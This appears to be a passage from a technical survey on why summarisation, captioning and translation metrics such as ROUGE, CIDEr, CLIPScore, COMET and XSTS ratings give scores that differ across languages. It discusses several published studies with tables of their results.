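A parallel test set removes the differences between articles. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 English news articles with expert-written summaries, which were machine-translated into 24 languages. Models read the English article and wrote a summary directly in the target language. The researchers calculated ROUGE and had a language model grade each summary out of 5.

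For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the results in some of the languages were:

| | Average grade | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 4.69 | 34.1 |
| Polish | 4.65 | 23.0 |
| Russian | 4.60 | 27.8 |
| Ukrainian | 4.51 | 22.5 |
| Khmer | 4.23 | 9.7 |
| Burmese | 4.09 | 27.4 |

French and Polish have nearly the same grade, but French scores 11 points higher on ROUGE-1. Ryu and colleagues used stemming for French and Russian but not for Polish or Ukrainian. The gap between Russian and Ukrainian was 8 points in XL-Sum and is 5 here, so using the same articles did not remove it. The software has no word splitter for Khmer, which is written without spaces between words. It has one for Burmese, which scores nearly three times as high as Khmer despite a lower grade.

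The grades may themselves run on a different scale in each language, which makes small differences unreliable. That is less of a problem when comparing models within one language:

| | French: grade | French: ROUGE-1 | Khmer: grade | Khmer: ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.17 | 30.9 | 1.18 | 2.4 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 4.41 | 34.7 | 4.45 | 7.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.53 | 35.5 | 3.90 | 6.6 |
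| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.69 | 34.1 | 4.23 | 9.7 |

The smallest model ranks last on both measures in both languages. Its Khmer summaries were close to useless, and their ROUGE score separates them from the others. But good Khmer summaries can score 7, while the weakest French summaries score 31. ROUGE can give a rough ranking within each language even when its scales differ greatly between languages. It is less reliable for models of similar quality, since it ranks the model with the best French grade third.

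### Agreement with human ratings in eight languages

To rank summarisers within one language, a metric only needs to give better summaries higher scores. Researchers usually test this by correlating the metric's scores with human ratings. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the correlation. A metric could therefore have the same correlation with human ratings in every language even if the same score meant a different level of quality in each.

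*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) reports the most detailed test, which covers two languages from each of four types: isolating, agglutinative, low-fusional and high-fusional. In isolating languages, such as Chinese, a word typically has a single meaningful part. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, string together endings with one meaning each. In fusional languages, one ending merges several meanings, as in Spanish *habló*, where *-ó* marks both the past tense and "he" or "she". High-fusional languages merge more than low-fusional ones.

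GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro summarised 400 articles in each language. The articles came from XL-Sum, except for the Hebrew ones, because XL-Sum doesn't cover Hebrew. In an earlier trial, ratings had been too similar to be useful, so the researchers damaged a third of the summaries, for instance by swapping names or inserting an unrelated sentence. Raters first answered a question about the article to show they understood it, then scored each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence and for completeness. The researchers planned to have three raters per summary, but Japanese had only one rater in total.

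These are the correlations between ROUGE-1 and the coherence ratings:

| Type | Both languages together | Each language separately |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating | 0.20 | Chinese 0.09, Yoruba 0.12 |
| Agglutinative | 0.27 | Japanese 0.25, Turkish 0.33 |
| Low fusional | 0.11 | Spanish 0.18, Ukrainian 0.09 |
| High fusional | −0.25 | Arabic 0.10, Hebrew −0.31 |

Mondshine and colleagues conclude that ROUGE agrees less with people in fusional languages than in isolating or agglutinative ones. The middle column supports this, but the right-hand column does not support it well. Arabic, a high-fusional language, is level with Chinese and Yoruba, and Spanish is above both. Arabic has a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.10 for Chinese and 0.08 for Turkish, and with 400 summaries the margin of error on correlations this small is about 0.10 either way. The negative result for high-fusional languages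 comes entirely from Hebrew.

Combining two languages can also produce a stronger correlation than in either language alone. The correlation between ROUGE and ratings is 0.09 in Chinese and 0.12 in Yoruba, but 0.20 when the two are combined. This can happen if one language has both higher ROUGE scores and higher ratings on average, perhaps because its raters are more generous. The combined figure then partly measures the difference between the languages' scales. For chrF, the combined correlation in high-fusional languages is −0.46, but it is 0.09 in Arabic and −0.21 in Hebrew.

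The Hebrew ratings seem to be on a different scale from the others. Their coherence scores average 3.8 with a standard deviation of 1.1, but on a scale from 1 to 4, an average of 3.8 allows a standard deviation of at most about 0.8. Combining these ratings with the Arabic ones, which average 2.6, is therefore especially risky.

The software may explain part of the Hebrew result. When Mondshine and colleagues split words into smaller pieces before calculating ROUGE-L, its correlation with coherence rose from −0.26 to 0.46 in Hebrew, but only from 0.06 to 0.09 in Arabic. If merged endings were the main problem, Arabic should have gained more. They describe the unadapted metrics as English-based, and if the program deleted Hebrew letters, it would have had little left to compare except numbers and foreign names. Whatever the cause, the result is a good reason not to use the unadapted metric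 in Hebrew.

The damage to the summaries also differed between languages. To make a summary less coherent, the researchers replaced verbs with their dictionary forms. They had no software to do this in Chinese, Japanese and Yoruba, so they deleted random words and changed conjunctions instead. ROUGE may detect one kind of damage better than the other. In Turkish, for example, replacing a verb with its dictionary form removes the endings required for an unstemmed match. This might help explain why Turkish has the highest correlation for coherence and one of the lowest for completeness.

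### Six Indian languages

*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) uses summaries from models of varying quality instead of artificially damaged ones. Three models summarised 150 XL-Sum articles in each of Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. Two native speakers per language rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the researchers dropped summaries on which the raters disagreed strongly.

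They tried 48 versions of ROUGE. The best was ROUGE-2 with recall only and common words such as "the" removed:

| | ROUGE-2 recall | DeepSeek-V3 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the article | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Focus on relevant points | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Coverage of the main points | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Coherence | 0.14 | 0.23 |

ROUGE did about as well as a much more sophisticated grader on content but clearly worse on coherence, which word pairs can hardly capture. The comparison slightly favors ROUGE because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the best of its 48 versions. ROUGE ordered two of the three pairs of models as the raters did, a result that a random order would match or beat half the time.

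The leading metrics agreed most with human ratings of summaries in Telugu and least in Marathi. Model graders showed the same pattern, so the way ROUGE counts words is unlikely to be the main cause. The two Marathi raters agreed with each other less than the Telugu raters did, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.89, and inconsistent ratings lower the correlation for every metric. Summary length may also matter. In Telugu, Command R+ wrote summaries about a third as long as the other two models did, and short summaries tend to score lower on recall. If the raters also found them incomplete, ROUGE would agree with the raters more in Telugu for reasons unrelated to the language.

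### Unequal scales or unequal reliability

ROUGE could fail in two ways. It could rank summaries equally well in every language but score them on different scales, or it could rank them well in some languages and badly in others. The evidence for different scales is strong. The software applies different rules to different languages, and scores still differ widely between languages when the articles are the same and the summaries differ little in quality by another measure.

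The evidence that ROUGE ranks summaries better in some languages than in others is weaker. The difference between Turkish and Chinese in coherence is too large to be due to chance, but it disappears for completeness and may reflect the different kinds of damage. ROUGE fails most clearly in Hebrew, though the cause is uncertain. Neither study includes English, so they can't show whether ROUGE is more reliable in English. *Re-evaluating evaluation for multilingual summarization*, a small pilot study with ratings in English, Chinese and Indonesian, concludes that standard metrics fail outside English.

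The correlations also suggest that ROUGE is a poor measure of the quality of single summaries in most of these languages. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.09, as in Chinese, means that ROUGE gives the better of two random summaries the higher score 53 per cent of the time. The figure is 61 per cent in Turkish and 40 per cent in Hebrew, which is below chance. Averages over hundreds of articles are more reliable, but averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as a bias towards longer summaries. To test whether a language's type affects reliability, researchers would need many more languages of each type, all with the same kinds of damage, the same rating scale and suitable word-splitting rules.

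## Captions for the same photographs in 36 languages: Crossmodal-3600

A photograph looks the same to speakers of every language, whereas translating a sentence can change how hard it is. *Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the same 3,600 photographs to test captioning in 36 languages, unlike MaRVL, which has different photographs for each language. People wrote the reference captions separately in each language, so these differ even though the images are the same. This puts the test somewhere between a parallel and a localised one.

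### One photograph, many descriptions

The photographs come from Open Images, a public collection, and have GPS coordinates. Researchers at Google tried to choose 100 for each language from places where people speak it. They mostly succeeded, but the 100 for Hindi could come from anywhere in the world because those from the region had already gone to Bengali and Telugu. Every language uses all 3,600 photographs, so this doesn't put Hindi at a disadvantage in the overall scores.

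Thapliyal and colleagues wanted captions in a consistent style that did not read like translations. The annotators first rated a model's English captions for 15 photographs, to learn the intended style. They then described the same photographs in their own language without seeing the English captions.

Annotators following a consistent style could still mention different things. One photograph shows a row of old racing cars in the Porsche museum in Stuttgart. A German annotator named the car model, the museum and the city. A Spanish annotator mentioned the number 42 on the front car, and a Romanian annotator took the cars for toys on a white shelf. The two English captions mention only classic or vintage cars on display. A captioning model that wrote "a silver racing car with the number 42" in every language would match the references much better in Spanish than in English.

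Average caption length also ranges from 5.0 words in Cusco Quechua to 18.0 in Vietnamese. Quechua uses word endings for much of what Vietnamese expresses with separate words, but the Vietnamese captions also have twice as many characters, so they may contain more detail.

Most photographs have two captions per language. Bengali has only one caption for each photograph, and Maori has only one for about two-thirds of them. In German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Italian, more than a third of the photographs have at least three. Caption quality may also vary between languages. Annotators rated 600 captions in each language and judged 96.5 per cent of the English ones good or excellent, but only 70 per cent of the Swahili ones. Each language had its own raters, so part of this difference may come from some raters being stricter than others.

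### How CIDEr works

Vedantam and colleagues introduced CIDEr in 2015 to compare a caption with several references. BLEU counts a match on "the" as much as a match on "convertible", while CIDEr gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in the test set. For runs of one to four words, the weight of an n-gram in a caption is

weight = count in the caption × log(all photographs / photographs with the n-gram in their references)

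With 3,600 photographs, the logarithm is 0.7 for a word that occurs in the references of half the photographs and 4.6 for a word that occurs in the references of 36. A word that occurs in the references of every photograph has a weight of zero.

The weights of all the n-grams in a caption form a vector, and CIDEr compares the output's vector with the reference's by their cosine:

cosine = Σ (output weight × reference weight) / (√Σ output weight² × √Σ reference weight²)

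The cosine is 1 if the two captions have the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 if they share no n-grams with nonzero weight. CIDEr averages the cosines over the references and then over the four n-gram lengths. The usual software multiplies the result by 10, and many papers multiply it by another 100, so a score of 0.584 in one paper would be 58.4 in another.

Word endings lower CIDEr in two ways. As with BLEU, a wrong ending stops a word from matching. Endings also make each form of a word rarer, which increases its weight. If "museum" occurs in the references of 100 photographs, its weight is log(3,600/100), or 3.6. In a language that spreads the same mentions evenly over four case endings, each form occurs in the references of 25 photographs and has a weight of 5.0. If two captions of two words each share a word of weight 3.6 but have "museum" in different forms, their single-word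 cosine is 0.34, compared with 0.50 if both words had the same weight.

One wrong word breaks a larger share of the n-grams in a short caption than in a long one. If all n-grams had equal weight, a wrong word in the middle of a five-word caption would reduce the average cosine similarity to 0.33, compared with 0.84 for an 18-word caption. But a longer caption also gives the annotator more details to choose from, and the model's caption is unlikely to mention all the same ones. A common variant, CIDEr-D, also penalizes differences in length. A difference of six words multiplies the similarity by 0.61, and such differences are more likely in Vietnamese than in Quechua.

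An extra reference caption tends to raise BLEU, but CIDEr averages over the references, so a third caption mainly makes the score less dependent on what one annotator happened to mention. Scores in Bengali, which has one caption per photograph, are the most dependent on a single annotator's choices.

Thapliyal and colleagues trained four captioning models on English captions that they had machine-translated into 34 other languages. These are the scores of the best one in some of the languages:

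| | Words per caption | Captions per photograph | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.4 | 2.0 | 0.584 |
| Maori | 11.7 | 1.3 | 0.405 |
| Vietnamese | 18.0 | 2.0 | 0.336 |
| German | 11.2 | 2.4 | 0.224 |
| Romanian | 15.6 | 2.0 | 0.188 |
| Finnish | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.177 |

All four models scored much higher in Maori than in German. They probably don't write Maori better than German, since far more German text is available for training. German has more word endings and long compounds, and the German annotators often gave specific details, as in the Porsche caption.

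### Equal preferences, unequal gaps

The strongest evidence that CIDEr's slope differs by language comes from a human comparison of the same models. For 600 of the photographs, three annotators saw captions from two models side by side and either chose the better one or called them similar. The *preference margin* is the percentage of photographs on which most annotators preferred the first model, minus the percentage on which most preferred the second.

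Two of the models had the same design and both learned from translated captions for COCO, a widely used set of photographs. One had also trained beforehand on about 3 million captions from the web, and raters preferred it by similar margins in four languages:

| | Preference margin | CIDEr, stronger model | CIDEr, weaker model | CIDEr gap | Gap per 10 points of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
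| English | 38.9 | 0.584 | 0.297 | 0.287 | 0.074 |
| Spanish | 36.5 | 0.425 | 0.194 | 0.231 | 0.063 |
| Hindi | 36.5 | 0.197 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 41.2 | 0.202 | 0.087 | 0.115 | 0.028 |

The two model columns in the published comparison appear to be swapped. The comparison gives the margins and gaps as negative numbers, which would mean that the model with extra training scored lower, but in the separately listed scores it has the higher CIDEr in all four languages. A swap wouldn't affect the sizes of the margins and gaps.

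The preference margins in Spanish and Hindi are identical, but the CIDEr gap is more than twice as large in Spanish. At these rates, a CIDEr lead of 0.1 corresponds to a preference margin of about 14 points in English and 37 in Hindi. Someone who looked only at CIDEr would conclude that the extra training had helped English nearly three times as much as Hindi.

The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 600 photographs the 95 per cent margin of error on each preference margin is at most about 7 points. Calculating CIDEr on only the 600 photographs that people rated also gives much the same pattern, with gaps of 0.277 in English and 0.108 in Hindi.

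The exact ratio is less certain, because CIDEr and preference do not follow a straight line even within one language. For another pair of models in English, a preference margin of 14 points came with a CIDEr gap of only 0.039. That is 0.028 per 10 points, the same rate as in Hindi. Fitting a line through zero to all six pairs of models gives 0.074 per 10 points for English, 0.066 for Spanish, 0.027 for Hindi and 0.028 for Chinese. These figures are close to those in the table, partly because the largest gaps have the most influence on the fit.

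The preference margin also measures how often people preferred a model, not by how much. The English and Hindi margins could be equal even if the stronger model's captions were far better in English and only slightly better in Hindi. Raters recorded the size of the difference on a seven-point scale from "much better" to "much worse", but the margins don't use it.

The ratio between the two models' scores varies much less across languages than the gap does. The stronger model's CIDEr is 2.0 times the weaker one's in English, 2.2 in Spanish, 2.0 in Hindi and 2.3 in Chinese. If the offset is zero, dividing one model's score by another's in the same language cancels the slope. CIDEr's offset is probably small, because the metric gives little weight to the common words that unrelated captions share. A relative gain may therefore be less misleading than a gain in points when comparing improvements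 across languages. It still can't show whether a model writes better captions in English than in Hindi, because that requires knowing the slope for each language.

### Where a Chinese word ends

Chinese is the least certain of the four cases because CIDEr is calculated from words, and Chinese has no spaces between them. Thapliyal and colleagues reported an average of 1.0 word per caption in Chinese and Japanese and 1.2 in Thai, so they counted nearly every caption as a single word. If they had calculated CIDEr the same way, a caption could have scored only by matching a reference exactly. The Chinese score of 0.202 is far too high for that, so they must have split the text first. They don't say how, mentioning only that they removed punctuation, lowercased the text and used the default settings of the original CIDEr software.

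Splitting the Chinese captions differently would change how many points a given improvement adds to the score. But Hindi, which is written with spaces, shows almost the same rate, so the evidence for unequal slopes doesn't depend on Chinese.

The missing detail matters more when researchers compare new systems with the published scores. Ramos, Martins and Elliott (2023), in *LMCap*, built a system that never processes the photograph directly. It finds English captions of similar images and gives them to a language model, which writes a caption in the target language. They compared it with the scores that Google had published:

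| | Google's best model | LMCap |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.584 | 0.452 |
| Spanish | 0.425 | 0.329 |
| Hindi | 0.197 | 0.132 |
| Chinese | 0.202 | 0.221 |

LMCap scores 67 to 77 per cent as high as the Google model in the first three languages, but 109 per cent as high in Chinese. LMCap may really be better in Chinese, or the two Chinese scores may be on different scales. Ramos and colleagues used SacreBLEU's tokenisation setting for Chinese, which makes every character a separate token, while Google's researchers may have split the captions into words. Scoring both systems' captions with the same software would settle the question.

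Other papers split text into words differently. *CONCAP* (2025) uses separate programs for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Hindi. *MUNIChus* (2026), a test of captions for news photographs, names its word splitters for Chinese and Japanese, which at least lets others reproduce the scores.

### Choosing between models

CIDEr can still be used to pick the better model within a language, despite the unequal slopes. Thapliyal and colleagues ran 65 comparisons between pairs of models in 32 languages. The CIDEr difference and the preference margin had a Spearman (rank-order) correlation of 0.92 across these comparisons.

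That figure somewhat overstates the agreement. The researchers entered each comparison twice, the second time with the models swapped and both signs flipped. If the model that raters preferred also has the higher CIDEr score, the two mirrored points lie on opposite sides of zero and raise the correlation, even if the size of the CIDEr difference is only weakly related to the size of the difference in ratings. For the 41 comparisons outside the four main languages, counting each one only once, in the published order, lowers the ordinary linear correlation from 0.84 to 0.63. That is still useful agreement, and the model that raters preferred also had the higher CIDEr score in 33 of the 41, with one tie.

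Translated references from COCO did much worse on these comparisons, matching the raters' choice in only 8 of the 41. The Spearman correlation was −0.52, against 0.84 for the new captions. The researchers had chosen these comparisons because scores from the two sets of references favoured different models or showed only small differences. This selection exaggerates the contrast, because when two metrics favour different models, one must be wrong whenever the other is right. In the four main languages, where people compared every pair of models, the correlations were 0.86 with the COCO references and 0.96 with the new ones.

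Translation itself does not seem to have been the main problem. In a footnote, Thapliyal and colleagues report that when they translated the English captions from Crossmodal-3600 into the other languages and used those as references, the correlations with human choices were comparable to those for captions written in each language. Translations from German, Greek, Hebrew, Hungarian and Swahili did about as well, sometimes slightly better. The COCO references may have done worse because they describe different photographs from the ones people rated, and all four models had trained on COCO captions.

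The researchers suggest that translated references work because their raters valued information over fluency, and CIDEr is also not very sensitive to fluency. Translated references are also useful for comparing languages, because references translated from a single source would mention the same details in every language. The number 42, for example, would appear in all of them or in none. Word endings, caption length and translation quality would still affect the scores.

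Comparing a model's scores on different photographs within one language is safer. Crossmodal-3600 records the region for which each photograph was chosen, so a developer can compare a model's scores for English captions of photographs from East Africa and from Britain. The language and the metric's word-matching rules stay the same, but the photographs may still differ in difficulty, and English-speaking annotators may have described unfamiliar scenes in vaguer terms.

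### Averages over 36 languages

Many developers reduce the results to a single number. *PaliGemma* (2024) and *CONCAP* report the average CIDEr over all 36 languages. *PaLI-X* (2023) compares the PaLI-X model with its predecessor, PaLI, using an average over 35 languages. PaLI leads by 53.6 to 53.1, although PaLI-X scores higher in 14 of the languages.

Such an average gives more influence to languages in which CIDEr rises faster with human preference. At the rates found for Google's earlier models, a preference margin of 10 points adds 7.4 CIDEr points in English and 2.7 in Hindi, on the scale that PaLI-X uses. A new model that gained 10 points of preference in Hindi and lost 10 in English would have a lower average, even though human raters would judge the two changes equal. PaLI-X scored 4 points lower than PaLI in English, which alone lowered its average by 0.11. When the lead is as small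 as half a point, different weights could easily change which model comes first.

### Captions scored by characters or without references

*MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) scored captions for these photographs in 20 of the languages, using chrF instead of CIDEr. OpenAI's GPT-4-Vision scored highest in French, followed by Italian, Spanish and English, and very poorly in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The researchers concluded that the model was good at European languages and those written in Latin script.

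GPT-4-Vision may well have been weaker in the three Asian languages, but chrF gives lower scores in Chinese and Japanese even when the output is useful. On CIDEr, all four of Google's models scored higher in Thai than in French. These are different models from GPT-4-Vision, so this does not prove that the change of metric reversed the order. Scoring one model's captions with both metrics would show how much the order depends on the metric.

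The number of reference captions may also have helped some European languages. The smaller LLaVA models matched or beat their English scores in French, German, Dutch, Spanish and Italian. These are also the only five languages in the test with a third caption for a large share of the photographs, from 23 per cent in Dutch to 39 per cent in Spanish. SacreBLEU's version of chrF uses the best-matching reference, so an extra caption can raise a score but never lower it. If Ahuja and colleagues used all the references this way, English was at a disadvantage with just two. The five languages also have plenty of training text, which could explain their high scores too, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations. Using two references for every photograph would remove any advantage from extra captions.

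CLIPScore avoids references altogether. It relies on CLIP, a type of model that turns images and texts into vectors and learns to place matching pairs close together. The score depends on the cosine between the caption's vector and the image's:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

This removes the effects of word endings and of what the annotators chose to mention, but makes the score depend on how well CLIP handles each language. Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, tested a multilingual version. They took English captions that people had already rated, machine-translated them into nine languages, and assumed each rating still applied to the translation. The rank correlation between CLIPScore and the ratings was 0.82 in English and 0.80 to 0.82 in the other languages. Further training raised it to 0.83 to 0.84 in all ten languages.

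These correlations show that CLIPScore is about equally good at ranking captions within each of those languages. As with ROUGE, they don't show that equally good captions get the same score in different languages. The translated captions could help check this. If the Korean versions scored lower on average than the English originals after poor translations were removed, CLIPScore would have a lower offset or slope in Korean.

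Gomes and colleagues also adapted MaRVL to test whether CLIPScore gives higher scores to matching photographs than to mismatched ones, and the results suggest that it is less reliable in some languages. With Tamil text, the multilingual version was right 85.7 per cent of the time, while an English-only version was right 92.8 per cent of the time on English translations of the same statements. For Turkish, the multilingual version did better, with 93.5 per cent on the original text against 87.7 per cent for the English-only version on the translations. The version with further training had Crossmodal-3600 in its training data, so its scores for captions of those photographs would not be independent.

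### Scoring what a caption says about a culture

A caption such as "a man in traditional clothing" may be correct and fluent but omit that the man is a well-known Saudi prince. Yadav and colleagues point out that overlap metrics such as CIDEr often miss such cultural nuances. CIDEr does give rare names a high weight, but a caption can make up for a missing name by matching other words.

In *MELLA*, Gao, Fei and colleagues (2025) therefore measured *keyword accuracy*. They collected images and their attached descriptions from websites in eight languages. They extracted keywords from each description by rarity, much as CIDEr weights its n-grams, and checked whether the model's output contained them. After training on other images from the same collection, the model InternVL2-8B scored 15.6 per cent in Czech, 5.1 in Korean and 2.5 in Vietnamese.

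These figures are weak evidence of which culture the model knows best. Each language has its own 100 test images, and the website descriptions in the wider collection are on average five times as long in Korean as in Serbian. Also, rare words are not always names of cultural objects or people, and a correct name with a different ending may not count as a match.

Even the improvement within each language is hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues also asked volunteers to compare the model's descriptions before and after training, and report that the results agree well with the automatic scores. In two languages they clearly do not:

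| | Keyword accuracy before | Keyword accuracy after | Preferred the original model | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1.2% | 8.4% | 69% | 16% |
| Thai | 3.7% | 4.5% | 0% | 95% |

The volunteers judged whole descriptions, so they may have disliked the Russian ones for reasons unrelated to cultural knowledge. But a gain in keyword accuracy doesn't mean the same improvement for users in every language.

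A language model that grades captions can accept synonyms and different word endings. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens*, used one for 1,152 images of Bengali food, history, politics and other subjects. People wrote the reference captions in standard Bangla, and Gemini 2.5 Flash translated them into English, Hindi and Urdu. Another model converted them into five Bangla dialects. Gemini then compared the tested models' captions with the references and gave each an overall grade from 0 to 1. As a check, the researchers had GPT-5-mini grade the captions too:

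| | Average grade from Gemini | Average grade from GPT-5-mini | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.572 | 0.542 | 0.60 |
| Standard Bangla | 0.504 | 0.505 | 0.37 |
| Hindi | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.82 |
| Urdu | 0.494 | 0.484 | 0.84 |

Crossmodal-3600 uses the same images in every language, and its references have nearly the same content, which removes two of the problems with comparing scores across languages. But English scores 0.068 higher than Bangla when Gemini grades the captions, and only 0.037 higher when GPT-5-mini grades the same captions. Almost half of the larger gap therefore depends on the choice of grader.

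Two experts reviewed 100 of Gemini's gradings and gave them about 91 points out of 100 for accuracy and reasoning. All 100 were in standard Bangla, the language in which the two graders agree least about individual captions. Nobody checked whether a grade of 0.5 in Bangla reflects the same quality as 0.5 in English. Gemini had also translated the references, so in English, Hindi and Urdu it may favour captions that resemble its own wording. Captions in standard Bangla would not have this advantage.

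## Human ratings on a shared scale, and metrics trained on them

Raters differ in strictness, so human ratings alone do not put languages on one scale. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta built translation models for 202 languages and had people rate the output in many of them. Hardly anyone can judge both Zulu and Georgian, so each language needs its own raters. To make their scores comparable, the raters for every language also score the same *calibration set*. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) explains and tests this method.

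### One scale and one set of sentences for all raters

The rating scale is called XSTS, short for cross-lingual semantic textual similarity. Raters compare a sentence with its translation, without knowing which is which, and score how closely the meanings match:

| Score | Relation between the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 | Different topics, or less than half of the main ideas in common |
| 2 | Some details in common, but important information differs or is missing |
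| 3 | Mostly equivalent, with differences only in unimportant details |
| 4 | Paraphrases that differ only in expression, such as formality or emphasis |
| 5 | Exactly equivalent in meaning and style |

"James voted for Biden" and "Biden voted for James" would score 2. Bad grammar does not lower the score, partly because raters disagree more about fluency than about meaning.

In a trial with six languages, raters using a four-point version of XSTS agreed with each other more than raters using an older method, direct assessment. Average agreement was 0.55 for XSTS and 0.43 for direct assessment, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But XSTS agreement ranged from 0.12 for Indonesian into English to 0.99 for English into Indonesian, so a common scale did not make raters equally consistent.

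The calibration set has 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each a machine translation and a human reference. All the raters know English, so they can all score the same pairs. Licht and colleagues chose pairs of widely varying quality on which several earlier raters had agreed, which gave the set a consensus score. They then adjusted each language's average:

adjusted score = raw score + (consensus score − raters' average on the calibration set)

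If the consensus is 3.0 and the raters for one language average 3.2, they are too lenient by 0.2, so 0.2 comes off their average for the translations. These are some of the results for translation into English:

| | Raw score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | −0.30 | 4.64 |
| Slovenian | 4.88 | −0.41 | 4.47 |
| Portuguese | 4.61 | +0.04 | 4.65 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | +0.49 | 4.19 |

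Slovenian is 1.18 points ahead of Bulgarian in the raw scores and 0.28 points ahead after the adjustment, so differences in strictness seem to explain about three-quarters of the gap.

There are no true scores to check the adjusted ones against, so Licht and colleagues compared them with a version of BLEU across 14 languages. After adjustment, the correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95 for translation into English and from 0.71 to 0.77 for translation out of English. BLEU is a reasonable check for translation into English because the English references were the same for every source language, but it is a weaker check for translation out of English. Even the result for translation into English is modest evidence, because it comes from 14 languages and is strongly influenced by one of them, Georgian, which scored only 1.04.

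### Whether raters are equally strict on both sets

The adjustment is correct only if raters judge two English sentences as strictly as they judge a sentence and its translation. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that it is fair to question this assumption. A translator who expects little from machine translation into Sindhi might rate it generously but still judge pairs of English sentences strictly.

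The published scores allow a partial check, because the raters also scored human translations. If the human translations are equally good in every language, their scores measure how strict the raters are on the real task. For translation into English, the adjustments implied by these scores correlate at 0.84 with those from the calibration set. This supports the assumption for good translations, though not for every language. The Bosnian raters look lenient by 0.26 points on the human translations but by only 0.02 on the calibration set. The check also doesn't test whether raters are equally strict about poor translations.

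The scores for human translations can serve as a second fixed point, so that the correction adjusts the slope as well as the offset. Suppose the correct averages are 3.0 for the calibration set and 4.7 for human translations, but the raters for one language give 3.2 and 4.6. Their averages are 1.4 points apart instead of 1.7, so the slope of the correction is 1.7/1.4, or 1.21. A raw score of 3.9 becomes 3.0 + 1.21 × (3.9 − 3.2), or 3.85, whereas adjusting only the offset gives 3.7. In Licht and colleagues' data, the two-point correction did slightly worse than the offset alone, with a 0.93 correlation with BLEU for translation into English, perhaps because the human translations were not equally good in all languages.

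### Metrics that predict human ratings

Collecting human ratings for every new version of a system is too slow and expensive, so researchers train metrics to predict them. COMET, one of the most widely used, starts from a multilingual language model that turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference into vectors. Another part of the network converts these vectors into a score, and training brings that score closer to the human ratings. Such a metric can give credit for a correct synonym, which BLEU can't.

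Google's MetricX is trained on MQM ratings, in which people mark each error. A major error usually counts for 5 points and a minor one for 1. MetricX predicts the total, so a lower score is better. xCOMET, a relative of COMET, is also designed to identify the errors. These metrics also have versions that work without a reference.

Detailed error ratings exist for only a few languages. A trained metric has to apply what it learned from them to all the others, including languages that its underlying model has barely encountered. *XQ-MEval* tests whether equal quality still gets equal scores. GPT-4o inserted major errors into correct translations of 102 English sentences, for instance by leaving out a phrase or changing its meaning. Native speakers rejected the unsuitable changes, and the researchers combined the rest into translations with up to five errors. These are the average scores in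 four of the nine languages:

| | COMET: 1 error | COMET: 5 errors | xCOMET: 1 error | xCOMET: 5 errors | MetricX: 1 error | MetricX: 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87.4 | 64.4 | 91.5 | 55.0 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Chinese | 90.4 | 75.1 | 82.9 | 37.7 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Lao | 88.2 | 71.2 | 63.7 | 21.0 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| Sinhala | 92.5 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 9.8 |

An xCOMET score of about 65 corresponds to one major error in Lao but four in German. Lao translations with two errors get a MetricX score of 5.5, which is worse than the score for German translations with five.

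Scores also fall at different rates in the two languages as errors are added. Between one error and five, xCOMET falls by 36 points in German and 49 in Sinhala, while COMET falls by 23 in German and only 13 in Sinhala. If the inserted errors had been more serious in Sinhala, both metrics should have fallen further there. Much of the difference must therefore come from the metrics, and no single correction for Sinhala would suit both.

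On xCOMET, Lao and Sinhala score well below the other seven languages at every number of errors. Neither has detailed error ratings for training. Vietnamese and Indonesian also lack them, but score 82 and 84 with one error, about the same as Chinese. A lack of ratings alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores. The underlying model may have learned less Lao and Sinhala.

The inserted errors may differ from those real translation systems make, and only one native speaker checked each of Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese. But the researchers found a similar problem when real systems translated from English into German and Russian. Translations with similar human ratings got different metric scores in the two languages, especially from xCOMET.

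WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, compares metrics with human judgements each year. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while established metrics that use references did better on individual passages. Handling a wide range of languages remained a major challenge in all three of that year's tasks. But as with ROUGE, a metric's agreement with human judgements within each language doesn't show that its scale is the same across languages.

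### Language models as graders

A general-purpose language model can grade translations without special training if it receives the instructions that human raters get. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, tested four such models on translations from WMT25 in 14 language pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

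alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

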